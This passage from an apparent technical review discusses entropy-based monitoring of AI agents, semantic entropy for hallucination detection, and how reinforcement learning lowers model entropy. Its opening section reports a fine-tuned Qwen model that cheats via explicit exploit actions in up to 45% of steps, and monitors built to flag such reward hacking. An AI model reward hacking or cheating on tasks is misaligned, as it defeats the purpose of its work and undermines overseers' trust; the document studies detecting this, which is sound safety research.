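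The monitor used two signals from inside the model to predict, one step ahead, whether the agent's action would be bad. One was the score from a classifier trained to recognise reward-hacking patterns in the model's activations (its internal numerical states). The other was token entropy during the reasoning, summarised by its average, final value and trend.

The table shows the results for Qwen. "Bad" actions include invalid moves and moves that undo progress, and "exploits" are explicit cheating actions. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, summarises the share of flagged steps that are correct across all thresholds. A random score gets an AUPRC equal to the share of positive cases, so the table gives the gain over that baseline.

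| Target | Signals | AUROC | AUPRC gain | Found by flagging the riskiest 20% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad action | Activation score | 0.565 | 0.020 | 19.7% |
| Bad action | Entropy | 0.601 | 0.102 | 25.7% |
| Bad action | All signals plus context | 0.667 | 0.164 | 30.6% |
| Exploit | Activation score | 0.769 | 0.109 | 67.9% |
| Exploit | Activation score plus entropy | 0.744 | 0.131 | 61.4% |
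| Exploit | All signals plus context | 0.756 | 0.111 | 60.3% |

Entropy was the better of the two signals for detecting bad actions in general, but neither worked well. Using entropy to flag 20% of steps found 25.7% of the bad actions, compared with the 20% expected from flagging steps at random. Adding context, such as the previous action and how far the run had progressed, helped more.

Adding entropy to the activation score raised the AUPRC gain for exploits but lowered the AUROC. When the monitor flagged a fifth of the steps, it detected about 12 fewer of the 184 exploits with entropy than without it. Only 2.5% of steps were exploits, so even the activation score alone would be wrong about more than nine in ten of the steps it flagged.

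The Qwen results pool the five versions, so some of entropy's apparent value may come from differences between them. The control version, which saw only harmless examples, had an average entropy of 0.589, and 43% of its actions were bad. The version with an even mixture averaged 0.465, and 77% of its actions were bad. A monitor could therefore do better than chance just by distinguishing the versions, which wouldn't help an operator who runs a single model and wants to know which of its steps are risky.

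### Confident errors

The same experiment shows why monitoring entropy can miss unwanted behaviour. The even-mixture version of Qwen cheated in 45% of its actions, and the version trained only on reward-hacking examples cheated in 1.9%. Both had an average entropy of 0.465, below that of the control version. Fine-tuning had made the output of both versions more predictable, including the one that often cheated.

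An agent can be confident when it makes an ordinary mistake. Suppose an agent has to free up disk space and wrongly believes that a folder contains old backups. If it gives deleting the folder a probability of 0.99 and asking the user 0.01, its action entropy is 0.08 bits. Another agent that gives equal probability to two equally safe ways of compressing the files has an entropy of 1 bit. A high-entropy alarm would stop the second agent and let the first delete the folder. A low-entropy alarm would stop the first agent, but also every agent confidently doing the right thing.

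More confident runs can be more likely to fail. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) tested a related score, the probability a model assigned to its own text, as a predictor of success in simulated airline and retail customer service. The AUROC was 0.205 for airline tasks and 0.301 for retail, so higher probability tended to go with failure. A random score got 0.441 and 0.472 in the same test, which suggests that chance can move the AUROC several hundredths from 0.5, but not this far. Length could partly explain the result, because shorter texts get higher probabilities unless the score corrects for length, and an agent that gives up early writes less.

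*Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) restarted two Qwen3 base models' responses to maths problems from 32-token passages where entropy was high or low. Wrong responses recovered more often from the high-entropy passages and tended to fail again from the low-entropy ones, so trying again often doesn't fix a confident error. Right responses were less likely to succeed again from high-entropy passages. High entropy therefore seems to mark points where the outcome is still open, in both successful and failed runs. The repeated failures are also a problem for methods that look for disagreement among samples, because samples that all make the same mistake will agree.

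A monitor can catch some confident errors by checking what the agent does as well as how sure it is. *TRACER* notes that token-level confidence can stay high while an agent repeats itself or misuses tools. It scores each step on how surprising the text is, how much the agent repeats itself, how badly its actions match their results, and how poorly it coordinates with the user. The step's risk is the largest of the four weighted scores, so high confidence can't offset a bad mismatch. But a mismatch between an action and its result appears only after the action has run, which is too late to prevent damage such as a deleted folder.

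## Semantic entropy and disagreement about meaning

Token entropy includes uncertainty about wording, so it can be high even when a model is sure of its answer. Suppose someone asks for the capital of France, and the model gives equal probability to starting its answer with "Paris", "It's" or "The". The token entropy at that position is 1.58 bits, even though all three openings lead to the same answer.

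Semantic entropy avoids this problem by comparing meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) develops it to find factual errors, building on a 2023 conference paper by three of the same authors.

### Sampling answers and grouping them

The method has four steps:

1. The monitor samples several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten, at temperature 1.
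2. It compares each answer with one member of every existing group. A second language model judges whether each of the two answers entails (logically implies) the other. If both do, the new answer joins the group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
3. It adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescales the totals so that they sum to one.
4. It calculates the entropy of the groups.

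If $p(s)$ is the probability of answer $s$ and $C_i$ is a group, the calculation is

$$P(C_i) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i} p(s)}{\sum_j \sum_{s \in C_j} p(s)}, \qquad H = -\sum_i P(C_i)\log_2 P(C_i).$$

Entailment has to hold in both directions because one answer can imply another without meaning the same thing. "She was born in Lyon" implies "She was born in France", but the second does not imply the first, so these answers belong in different groups.

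Longer answers have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens. To correct for this, Farquhar and colleagues base $p(s)$ on the average log-probability per token. When probabilities are unavailable, they use the share of samples in each group. This "discrete" version performed about as well.

For example, suppose a monitor asks ten times when a bridge opened. Six answers give 1932, three give 1934 and one gives 1930. The discrete semantic entropy is

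$$0.6 \times 0.74 + 0.3 \times 1.74 + 0.1 \times 3.32 \approx 1.30 \text{ bits}.$$

If all ten answers had different wordings, the entropy over wordings would be 3.32 bits, even if they all gave the same year.

Now suppose the bridge opened in 1932 but all ten answers give 1934. The answers form one group with probability 1, so the semantic entropy is 0 bits, the same as for ten correct answers.

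### Arbitrary errors and consistent ones

Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, one model sometimes named the correct protein variant and sometimes a similar but incorrect one. The method isn't meant to detect misconceptions learned in training, lies told in pursuit of a reward or systematic errors in reasoning.

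"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and school-level maths. Some of these questions come with reference passages, but the models were not shown them because they made too few mistakes to study when they had the passages. Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for predicting wrong answers. The average was 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on hidden states.

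These scores count every wrong answer as a failure, including the consistent errors that semantic entropy can't detect, so they probably understate how well it detects confabulations.

The grouping can also go wrong. When one model gave the launch date of a satellite television service, some samples included the full date and others only the year. The judge put them in separate groups, which raised the semantic entropy of a correct answer.

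### Weaker results in later comparisons

Semantic entropy has lost much of its lead in newer tests. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compared it with less compute-intensive measures on ten models and eight question-answering datasets. The paper's own measure, the Calibrated Entropy Score, needs only one response. It takes the average and the highest token entropy in the response, finds where each falls among token entropies from a reference set, and combines the two positions.

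The table gives the average AUROC over the eight datasets for two of the ten models:

| Measure | Responses needed | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Several | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | Several | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Length-normalised entropy | One | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Calibrated Entropy Score, without labels | One | 0.66 | 0.68 |

On GPT-4o-mini, length-normalised entropy, a simple average over the response's tokens, beat standard semantic entropy on all eight datasets. The Calibrated Entropy Score beat semantic entropy in 72% of the 80 combinations of model and dataset, although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Token entropy mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about meaning, but in these tests that reduced accuracy less than the original results would suggest.

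Semantic entropy did particularly badly on GSM8K maths problems, with an AUROC of about 0.53 for both models. These problems take several steps to solve, so two solutions can reach the same answer by different routes, and a judge that compares whole solutions might treat them as different in meaning. Training may also make newer models' samples less varied, which would leave less disagreement to measure.

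*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) reported an even worse result for four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. With five samples per question, semantic entropy tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Asking the model to evaluate its own answer worked best, with an AUROC of 0.688, and a simpler measure of agreement between samples reached 0.638. However, Cherif pooled three subject areas whose error rates differed by a factor of up to 37. The reversal could be partly due to differences between subjects, for example if the models were consistently wrong in the hardest one.

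### Reducing the number of samples

Sampling five to ten answers takes five to ten times as much compute per question as sampling one, and grouping the answers by meaning adds more. If ten answers all differ in meaning, the monitor has to compare 45 pairs, checking entailment in both directions.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoid repeated sampling at runtime by training a linear classifier to predict from the model's hidden states whether semantic entropy is high or low. For each training question, they sample ten answers to determine the high or low label, and record the hidden state from one separate answer as the classifier's input. Training requires no information about which answers are correct.

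The probes distinguished high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.95. They also worked on the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. In one test, adding a passage that contained the answer raised a model's accuracy from 26% to 78% and cut its semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although it had been trained without such passages.

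The semantic entropy probes were less accurate than full sampling at detecting wrong answers. On unfamiliar tasks, they outperformed probes trained directly on correctness by 2 to 11 percentage points of AUROC. Because the semantic entropy probes learn to predict semantic entropy, they probably miss consistent errors too.

A probe takes little enough compute to run at every step of an agent's work, but one that works on factual questions may not work on actions. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found no studies of whether question-answering probes can predict the correctness of actions in long tool-using runs.

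Another way to use fewer samples is to get more information from each one. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its true semantic entropy is 0.47 bits. There is about a 35% chance that ten samples all give the first answer, which makes the discrete estimate zero.

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, address this with a Bayesian estimate. They start with a belief about how the model might divide its probability among meanings, then update it with each sample. Suppose there are two possible meanings, and every split of the probability between them is equally likely at first. The expected entropy is 0.66 bits after two matching samples and 0.36 bits after ten, while simple counting would give zero in both cases.

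The estimate also uses the probability of each sampled answer. If the model gives a sentence a probability of 0.9, the meaning of that sentence has a probability of at least 0.9. If there are only two possible meanings, the entropy is then at most 0.47 bits. The method can therefore work even with a single sample, which can't show disagreement on its own.

The monitor keeps sampling until the estimate is precise enough, so it takes more samples for harder questions. On average, Ciosek and colleagues needed 59% as many samples as the original method to match its AUROC. An agent would still need to generate several candidate actions at most steps.

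### When every sample is wrong

Better estimates of semantic entropy don't help detect errors that a model makes consistently, because the true entropy in these cases is close to zero. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure for such cases that uses the model's logits instead of its probabilities.

The softmax function depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 12 and 5 give the same two probabilities as logits of 22 and 15. Ma and colleagues argue that the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards, matters because logits tend to be larger on inputs that resemble the training data. They define a token's energy as minus its logit, so the leading token has an energy of −12 in the first case and −22 in the second. Lower energy should mean a more reliable answer.

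Their method samples and groups answers as before. It averages the energy over the tokens of each answer, adds these averages within each group, and divides by the total number of samples. A group therefore gets a lower energy if its answers have larger logits or if it contains more samples.

The tests covered two models on TriviaQA and a Chinese set of factual questions. Over all questions, energy raised the AUROC from 0.70–0.77 to 0.75–0.81. The table covers only questions whose sampled answers all had the same meaning. Semantic entropy is zero for all of these questions, so its AUROC is 0.5.

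| Model and questions | Share of answers that were wrong | AUROC of energy | Wrong answers caught at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 44% | 0.667 | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 25% | 0.621 | 13% |
| ERNIE-21B, Chinese | 23% | 0.589 | 12% |
| ERNIE-21B, TriviaQA | 14% | 0.658 | 17% |

Energy catches more than the 5% of wrong answers that random flagging would catch at the same false positive rate, but it still misses at least four out of five consistent errors. It also requires the logits, which commercial interfaces usually don't return. Standard training doesn't directly control the overall level of the logits, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, so this level may not track reliability in other models.

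### What makes two actions equivalent

To apply semantic entropy to an agent, a monitor can sample several candidates for the next action without executing them. It then has to group equivalent candidates. Entailment is little help in grouping them, because a command isn't a statement that can be true or false.

Lin and colleagues point out that two differently written database queries can return the same result, while two identical calls can return different results if the environment has changed in between. Whether two clicks on a website are equivalent depends on what the agent is trying to do. There are several possible rules, and each makes its own mistakes:

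| Two actions are equivalent if they... | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Use the same tool | Reading the right file and reading the wrong one count as the same |
| Use the same tool and arguments, ignoring formatting | Two queries with the same result count as different |
| Produce the same result | The monitor has to execute both, which is unsafe for actions such as sending e-mail |
| Serve the same purpose, according to another model | The judge may misunderstand the task |

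The simplest rule, grouping actions by tool and ignoring their arguments, may be enough for some agents. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* uses this rule and reads the probability of each tool directly from the model, with no repeated sampling. The paper also found that entropy drifts as a conversation gets longer, so it compares each reading with one from the same step in an undisturbed run of the same task.

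*Tools in the Loop* (2025) applies semantic entropy to question-answering systems that call tools. It groups only the final answers, because its tools are simple to call. It recommends also grouping the calls when the same call can be worded in many ways, such as when the tool is another language model that takes questions in ordinary English.

Even with perfect grouping, semantic entropy can be high because several different actions are good. Suppose an agent fixing a bug could sensibly read the failing test, read the source code or run the program. If ten samples split 4, 3 and 3 between these, the semantic entropy is 1.57 bits, which is higher than for the question about the bridge. The samples may differ only in which step comes first, with no uncertainty about what needs doing.

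Farquhar and colleagues had the same problem with long text. When they had GPT-4 write biographies, resampling a sentence might produce a fact about the person's family one time and one about their career the next. This variation showed uncertainty about the order of the facts, even if the model was confident in each one. They therefore split each biography into separate claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and measured the semantic entropy of the answers. On 150 claims about 21 people, this method detected errors better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

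A monitor could use this approach by asking an agent about its situation instead of its next action. For example, it could ask several times whether a delivery has arrived and measure how much the answers disagree. These questions have one right answer, so disagreement would be a clearer sign of trouble than disagreement about what to do next. But the monitor would need a way to choose the questions, and the agent might be consistently wrong about the delivery.

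### How uncertainty adds up over steps

Multiplying the separate success chances of an agent's steps gives its overall chance of success only if the failures are independent. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a two-step task in which one coin toss decides both outcomes. If both steps succeed on heads, the task has a 50% chance of success. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the task always fails. Each step has a 50% chance of success in both cases, so multiplying gives 25% for both.

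The gap can be much larger over a long run. Suppose each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time, and a single failure ruins the run. Multiplying the 20 probabilities gives a 36% chance of success. The true figure is 95% if all the failures occur in the same runs, and zero if they never occur together, because every run then contains exactly one failure.

In ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, Lin and colleagues found that agents were more likely to succeed at a step if they had succeeded at earlier ones. Multiplying the probabilities of success at each step therefore gave too low an estimate for runs longer than a few steps. It also assumes that agents can't recover from a failed step, which they often can. In experiments with four models and runs of up to 50 steps, the agents' own statements of confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the step number alone.

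Adding up entropies has a similar weakness, because the total grows with the length of the run. A healthy run of 30 steps at 0.5 bits each totals 15 bits, while a run that fails after five steps at 1.5 bits each totals 7.5. Averaging removes the effect of length, but it can hide one uncertain decision that determined everything after it.

*UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) tries to account for such decisions by dividing the uncertainty at each step into a part that belongs to the step itself and a part inherited from earlier choices. Suppose an agent is researching a person with a common name. It is equally likely to choose either of two people, and after that choice it is certain about every search. The entropy of the second step is zero once the first choice is fixed, but across many runs the second search would still be split evenly between the two people, so the second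 step inherits 1 bit of uncertainty.

Their method estimates this as follows:

1. At each step, it samples ten possible decisions and picks one at random to execute.
2. It continues until the run ends, then repeats the whole process to get ten runs.
3. It calculates the uncertainty of each step from the ten sampled decisions.
4. It estimates the inherited part from how much the earlier alternatives differed from the decisions that the agent executed.
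5. It combines the two parts, corrects for the length of the run and averages over the ten runs.

They tested five models on tasks in a Linux terminal and on StrategyQA, whose questions require several searches. The table gives the average AUROC for predicting wrong results:

| Measure | Linux tasks | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy without grouping, averaged over steps | 0.748 | 0.593 |
| Semantic entropy, averaged over steps | 0.738 | 0.574 |
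| UProp | 0.771 | 0.628 |

Grouping the decisions by meaning slightly reduced the average AUROC on both benchmarks, perhaps because sentence-based grouping suits actions poorly. Removing the inherited part lowered UProp's AUROC on the Linux tasks by 4 to 7 percentage points, depending on the model.

These results don't show that UProp could warn of a failure in time. It scores complete runs, and a 12-step task requires about 1,200 sampled decisions instead of 12. The agent also has to carry out the task ten times, which is fine in a test environment but not when the task involves paying a supplier.

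A simpler approach is to repeat the whole run and group only the final answers, as *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) does for agents that search the web. The answers can disagree because of an ambiguous question, weak evidence or a search engine that returned different pages, so the measure covers the whole process. It can't show which of these caused the disagreement, and it is available only after the runs finish. It could still be useful for checking an answer before another program relies on it.

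### Unanimous samples in a loop

When an agent is firmly stuck in a loop, all of its samples may propose the same useless action. The samples then form one group, so semantic entropy is zero, as it is when they all propose the right action.

Averaging over the run makes this worse, because each further step in the loop lowers the average and makes the run look more reliable. UProp doesn't solve the problem either, because a step on which all samples agree passes no uncertainty to later steps.

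In some loops, however, the sampled actions differ. At the loop points that *DeLoop* resampled, Qwen3-8B repeated its earlier call only about one time in six. Ten samples would typically contain only one or two repeats, so semantic entropy might well be high. Sampling again should easily break such loops.

The grouping step may be more useful here than the entropy. A monitor could compare the agent's chosen action with its previous actions, using the same rule it would use to compare samples. A rule that compares results would catch repeats even when the commands look different. This check requires no extra samples, so the monitor could sample only after finding a repeat, to choose a remedy. If the samples differed, it could pick another action from them. If they all agreed, sampling again would achieve little, and the harness would have to change the context.

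## How reinforcement learning lowers a model's entropy

Samples can also agree because training has narrowed the model's choices in general. Reinforcement learning usually lowers policy entropy, sometimes enough to change what level is normal for the trained agent.

### The training loop

Developers often train models on maths, coding and other tasks with checkable answers through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). One round works like this:

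1. The model writes several responses to each prompt. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, used 512 prompts per round and eight responses per prompt.
2. A program checks each response, for example by comparing its final answer with the correct one, and gives it a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The training software converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each response did than the others for the same prompt. A widely used algorithm called GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation.
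4. The software adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of tokens in responses with positive advantages, and to lower the probability of tokens in responses with negative ones.
5. The updated model writes new responses, and the cycle repeats.

If two of eight responses are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage, including tokens that had no effect on the result. If all eight responses are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

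### One update on three options

Suppose a model chooses between options A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If only A leads to a correct answer, the average reward is 0.6, so A has an advantage of 0.4 and the others have −0.6. (This example leaves out the division by the standard deviation.) A simple update rule, the natural policy gradient, multiplies each option's advantage by a step size and adds the result to its logit. With a step size of 1, one update gives:

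| | A | B | C | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| After, if A is correct | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| After, if C is correct | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1.49 |

The reinforcement learning update moves probability towards the correct option, so entropy falls when that option was already the most likely and rises when it was the least likely.

That rise is temporary. If C stays correct, entropy peaks at 1.50 bits after the second update and drops to 0.72 bits after the fourth, when C's probability is 0.86. A model that learns to choose one correct option reliably ends up with low entropy, whichever option it preferred at first.

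### Why the fall is so common

Cui and colleagues give a general rule for the change in entropy after a small update. For the natural policy gradient it is

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta \,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log \pi(a),\, A(a)\big),$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of option $a$, $A(a)$ is its advantage and $\eta$ is the step size. The covariance is positive when likely options tend to have high advantages, and entropy then falls. In the example, the rule predicts a fall of 0.34 bits if A is correct and a rise of 0.20 bits if C is. The actual changes are a fall of 0.42 and a rise of 0.19. The rule is more accurate for smaller steps.

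Pretrained models tend to be right more often when they are more confident, so the covariance usually starts positive. When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance was largest early on, then shrank but stayed positive, so entropy kept falling. The covariance was also larger for easier prompts. A few tokens had an outsized effect. At the first training step, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

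Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, tested the rule on two Qwen2.5 models trained with six different algorithms. The rule correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall between successive checkpoints (saved versions of the model) in 42 of 44 cases, and it also predicted the size of the change well.

*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) objects that Cui and colleagues' estimate wrongly treats different states as equivalent. This seems to affect mainly a shortcut that Cui's team uses in training, which compares each token with the average for the whole batch instead of with the alternatives at the same position. Yu, Li and Wu avoided the shortcut by using the full vocabulary at each position.

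### Trading entropy for reward

Cui and colleagues also found a simple relationship between entropy and performance. They trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on maths or coding, without adding anything to the training objective to keep entropy up. Accuracy on held-out problems closely followed

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $R$ is accuracy, $H$ is policy entropy in nats, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each model and dataset. (A summary box in the paper puts $b$ inside the exponential, but the main equation and the calculations that follow from it have it outside.) If $a$ were 0.1 and $b$ were 0.6, accuracy would be 33% at 1 nat, 44% at 0.5 nats and 50% at zero. Entropy can't go below zero, so 50% would be the ceiling.

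Entropy falls and performance improves mostly early in training. In runs of 2,400 gradient steps, the first 200 accounted for 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the performance gain. Cui and colleagues used only the first 36 steps to predict the final accuracy of Qwen2.5 models, with an average error of 0.5 percentage points on maths and 1.9 on coding.

The formula describes training without entropy control, and Cui and colleagues caution that it may not be universal. It also doesn't show that a model has to lose entropy to improve. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B while holding its entropy close to the starting level of 0.37. Its average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from 20.4% to 45.4%. Ordinary GRPO reached 45.0%, but its entropy ended at 0.018. (These entropies are presumably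 in nats, as is usual in training software.)

### Positive advantages and overconfidence

To find out which tokens cause the fall in entropy, Jin and colleagues trained one version of the model only on tokens with positive or zero advantages and another only on tokens with negative or zero advantages. The table also gives pass@64, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 64 attempts.

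| Training | Final entropy | Average accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| No negative advantages | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| No positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

Positive advantages lowered entropy, and negative ones raised it. Most of the tokens a model samples already have a high probability. Rewarding them increases that probability further, while penalising them moves probability to the alternatives. The trained models' final entropies differ by a factor of 60, but their accuracies are within three percentage points of each other.

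Deeper collapse also went with worse calibration: the model's confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Before training, the model generally gave its correct responses higher probabilities than its wrong ones. After GRPO, it was more confident in both, and the gap between them had narrowed. Jin and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised entropy. A coefficient of −0.001, which penalises entropy, made the overconfidence worse than under ordinary GRPO, while 0.001 reduced it and 0.002 reduced it further. The depth of the entropy collapse followed a similar order.

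The evidence for this is a set of plots of average log-probabilities, without a calibration score. Some narrowing is expected, because the logarithms of probabilities close to 1 are all close to zero. The gap between correct and wrong responses can therefore shrink even if the correct ones still rank higher, and an alarm depends on that ranking.

Yu, Li and Wu compared the token entropy of failed and successful responses to the same questions. Failed responses had higher entropy at all 12 checkpoints, and the difference was statistically clear at ten. The other two checkpoints had been trained with GTPO, an algorithm that drove entropy almost to zero. A deep collapse in entropy may therefore weaken the difference that a high-entropy alarm relies on, although each comparison covered only 40 to 57 questions.

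### Entropy bonuses

The traditional way to prevent entropy collapse is an entropy bonus, which adds the model's entropy, multiplied by a coefficient, to the training objective. The coefficient is hard to choose. When Cui and colleagues tried 0.0001 and 0.001, the bonus had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable, but the model did no better than the alternatives. A penalty for moving away from the original model also stabilised entropy but reduced accuracy.

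Verma (2026) had the same trouble with a search agent in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. Depending on the entropy bonus coefficient, entropy either kept collapsing or rose until the output became noise. Verma attributes this to changes in the downward pressure on entropy during training, which make a fixed bonus that is right at one point too weak or too strong later.

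An adaptive entropy bonus avoids this problem. Jin and colleagues used one that raises its coefficient when entropy is below a target and lowers it when entropy is above it. With a target of 0.2, entropy ended at 0.197.

### Clipping

GRPO usually makes several updates from each batch of responses. To keep the model from changing too much, it divides each token's new probability by its old one and stops using that token to update the model once the ratio leaves a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. The upper limit applies to tokens with positive advantages, and the lower limit to tokens with negative ones.

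The upper limit mostly affects rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.01 gets no further push once it passes 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit. Upper clipping therefore limits how much rare tokens can gain, which reduces entropy. Lower clipping stops the model from suppressing penalised tokens any further, which keeps alternatives available and raises entropy.

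*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) derives both effects mathematically. The results depend on a few tokens having most of the probability, as is typical of pretrained models. They apply even when the rewards are random, so clipping can lower a model's entropy when the rewards give it nothing to learn.

The names of these settings are confusing, because "Clip-Higher" means a higher upper limit and therefore less clipping. Jin and colleagues' experiments fit the theory:

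| Allowed ratio | Change from the default | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 1.20 | None | 0.018 |
| 0.80 to 1.28 | Less upper clipping | 0.539 |
| 0.72 to 1.20 | Less lower clipping | 0.016 |
| 0.88 to 1.20 | More lower clipping | 0.047 |
| No limits | No clipping | 0.067 |

Rounding errors during training can also lower entropy. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) found in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that common training software rounds log-probabilities to a 16-bit format, which makes the calculated ratio slightly too high on average. Tokens then reach the upper limit too early and the lower limit too late, and both effects reduce entropy. A software default could therefore give two developers models with different entropies, even if they use the same algorithm and data.

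Making more updates from each batch strengthens the existing trend in entropy. With the default limits, final entropy was 0.118 with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. With the higher upper limit, where entropy was rising, extra updates made it rise faster. Less varied training data also tended to lower entropy.

### Restraining a few influential tokens

Since a small number of tokens account for most of the covariance, Cui and colleagues designed two controls that act only on those tokens. Clip-Cov randomly selects some of the high-covariance tokens, about two in every 10,000 tokens overall, and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov keeps the highest-covariance tokens in the update but penalises changes to their probabilities.

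Both controls raised entropy and accuracy. The table gives average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with a higher upper limit | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

More entropy isn't always better. Cui and colleagues found no general relationship between the entropy level they produced and performance. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports that methods meant to prevent collapse can instead cause an "entropy explosion", in which random variation obscures the learning signal. In its experiments, raising the upper limit prevented collapse, but performance still stalled later in training.

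### Does low entropy mean a damaged model?

Some evidence suggests that low entropy does harm. Petrenko and colleagues found that test accuracy rose with the total entropy a model maintained over training. Models whose entropy collapsed early did much worse, including Qwen3-8B on AppWorld, a benchmark for agents. But differences in entropy that arose only in the final steps left performance largely unaffected. We therefore can't conclude much from a low reading on a finished model unless we also know when its entropy fell.

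*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes, however, that some researchers improved performance by deliberately minimising entropy. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.89 on a coding benchmark, 0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark and 0.05 on AIME 2025.

Policy entropy can fall simply because a model fails less often. It is an average over successful and failed responses, and the failed ones usually have higher entropy. If successful responses average 0.3 nats and failed ones 0.5, raising the success rate from 40% to 80% lowers policy entropy from 0.42 to 0.34 nats, even though neither kind of response has become more predictable.

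The GTPO models show what a model can lose when its entropy gets close to zero. Yu, Li and Wu tested them on MATH500, a set of maths problems, and estimated how much of the original model's variety of correct strategies remained after training.

| Model | Training | Accuracy on one attempt | Pass@64 | Variety of strategies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 48.6% | 92.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 63.8% | 93.0% | 94.2% |
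| Qwen2.5-3B | GTPO | 61.0% | 85.6% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 36.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 71.8% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GTPO | 71.0% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

On a single attempt, GTPO did almost as well as GRPO and far better than the untrained model, but with 64 attempts it solved fewer problems than the untrained model. Low entropy had left these models with fewer alternatives when the first attempt failed. An agent built on such a model might gain little from resampling a failed step. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between the methods may be noise.

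### A collapse in accuracy

In another run from the same comparison, Yu, Li and Wu trained the 7-billion-parameter model with Clip-Cov, and its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% between steps 3,600 and 4,000 and never recovered. (Their main results table gives 72.8% for step 3,600, and they don't explain the difference.) The model's responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share containing a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%.

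Nearly every response was now wrong, so most groups had no difference in reward for the model to learn from. Clip-Cov affects so few tokens that it did little to help the model recover.

This failure doesn't support an alarm for either low or high entropy, because the authors don't report how entropy changed. Endless repetition would have lowered it, and incoherent rambling would have raised it. Response length and the share of responses with a final answer, both simpler measures, clearly showed the problem. The 3-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov ended with one of the lowest entropies in the comparison and the highest average accuracy of any method at that size.

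### Productive and wasted falls in entropy

In Verma's experiments, low entropy occurred with both good and bad outcomes. In the first version of the search agent, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The agent's attempts at each question became so similar that their rewards stopped differing, and learning stalled. In a later experiment with a different model, entropy fell to between 0.05 and 0.08 while accuracy on held-out questions was still climbing. A rule that stopped training whenever entropy got too low would have ended that run, which was one of Verma's best.

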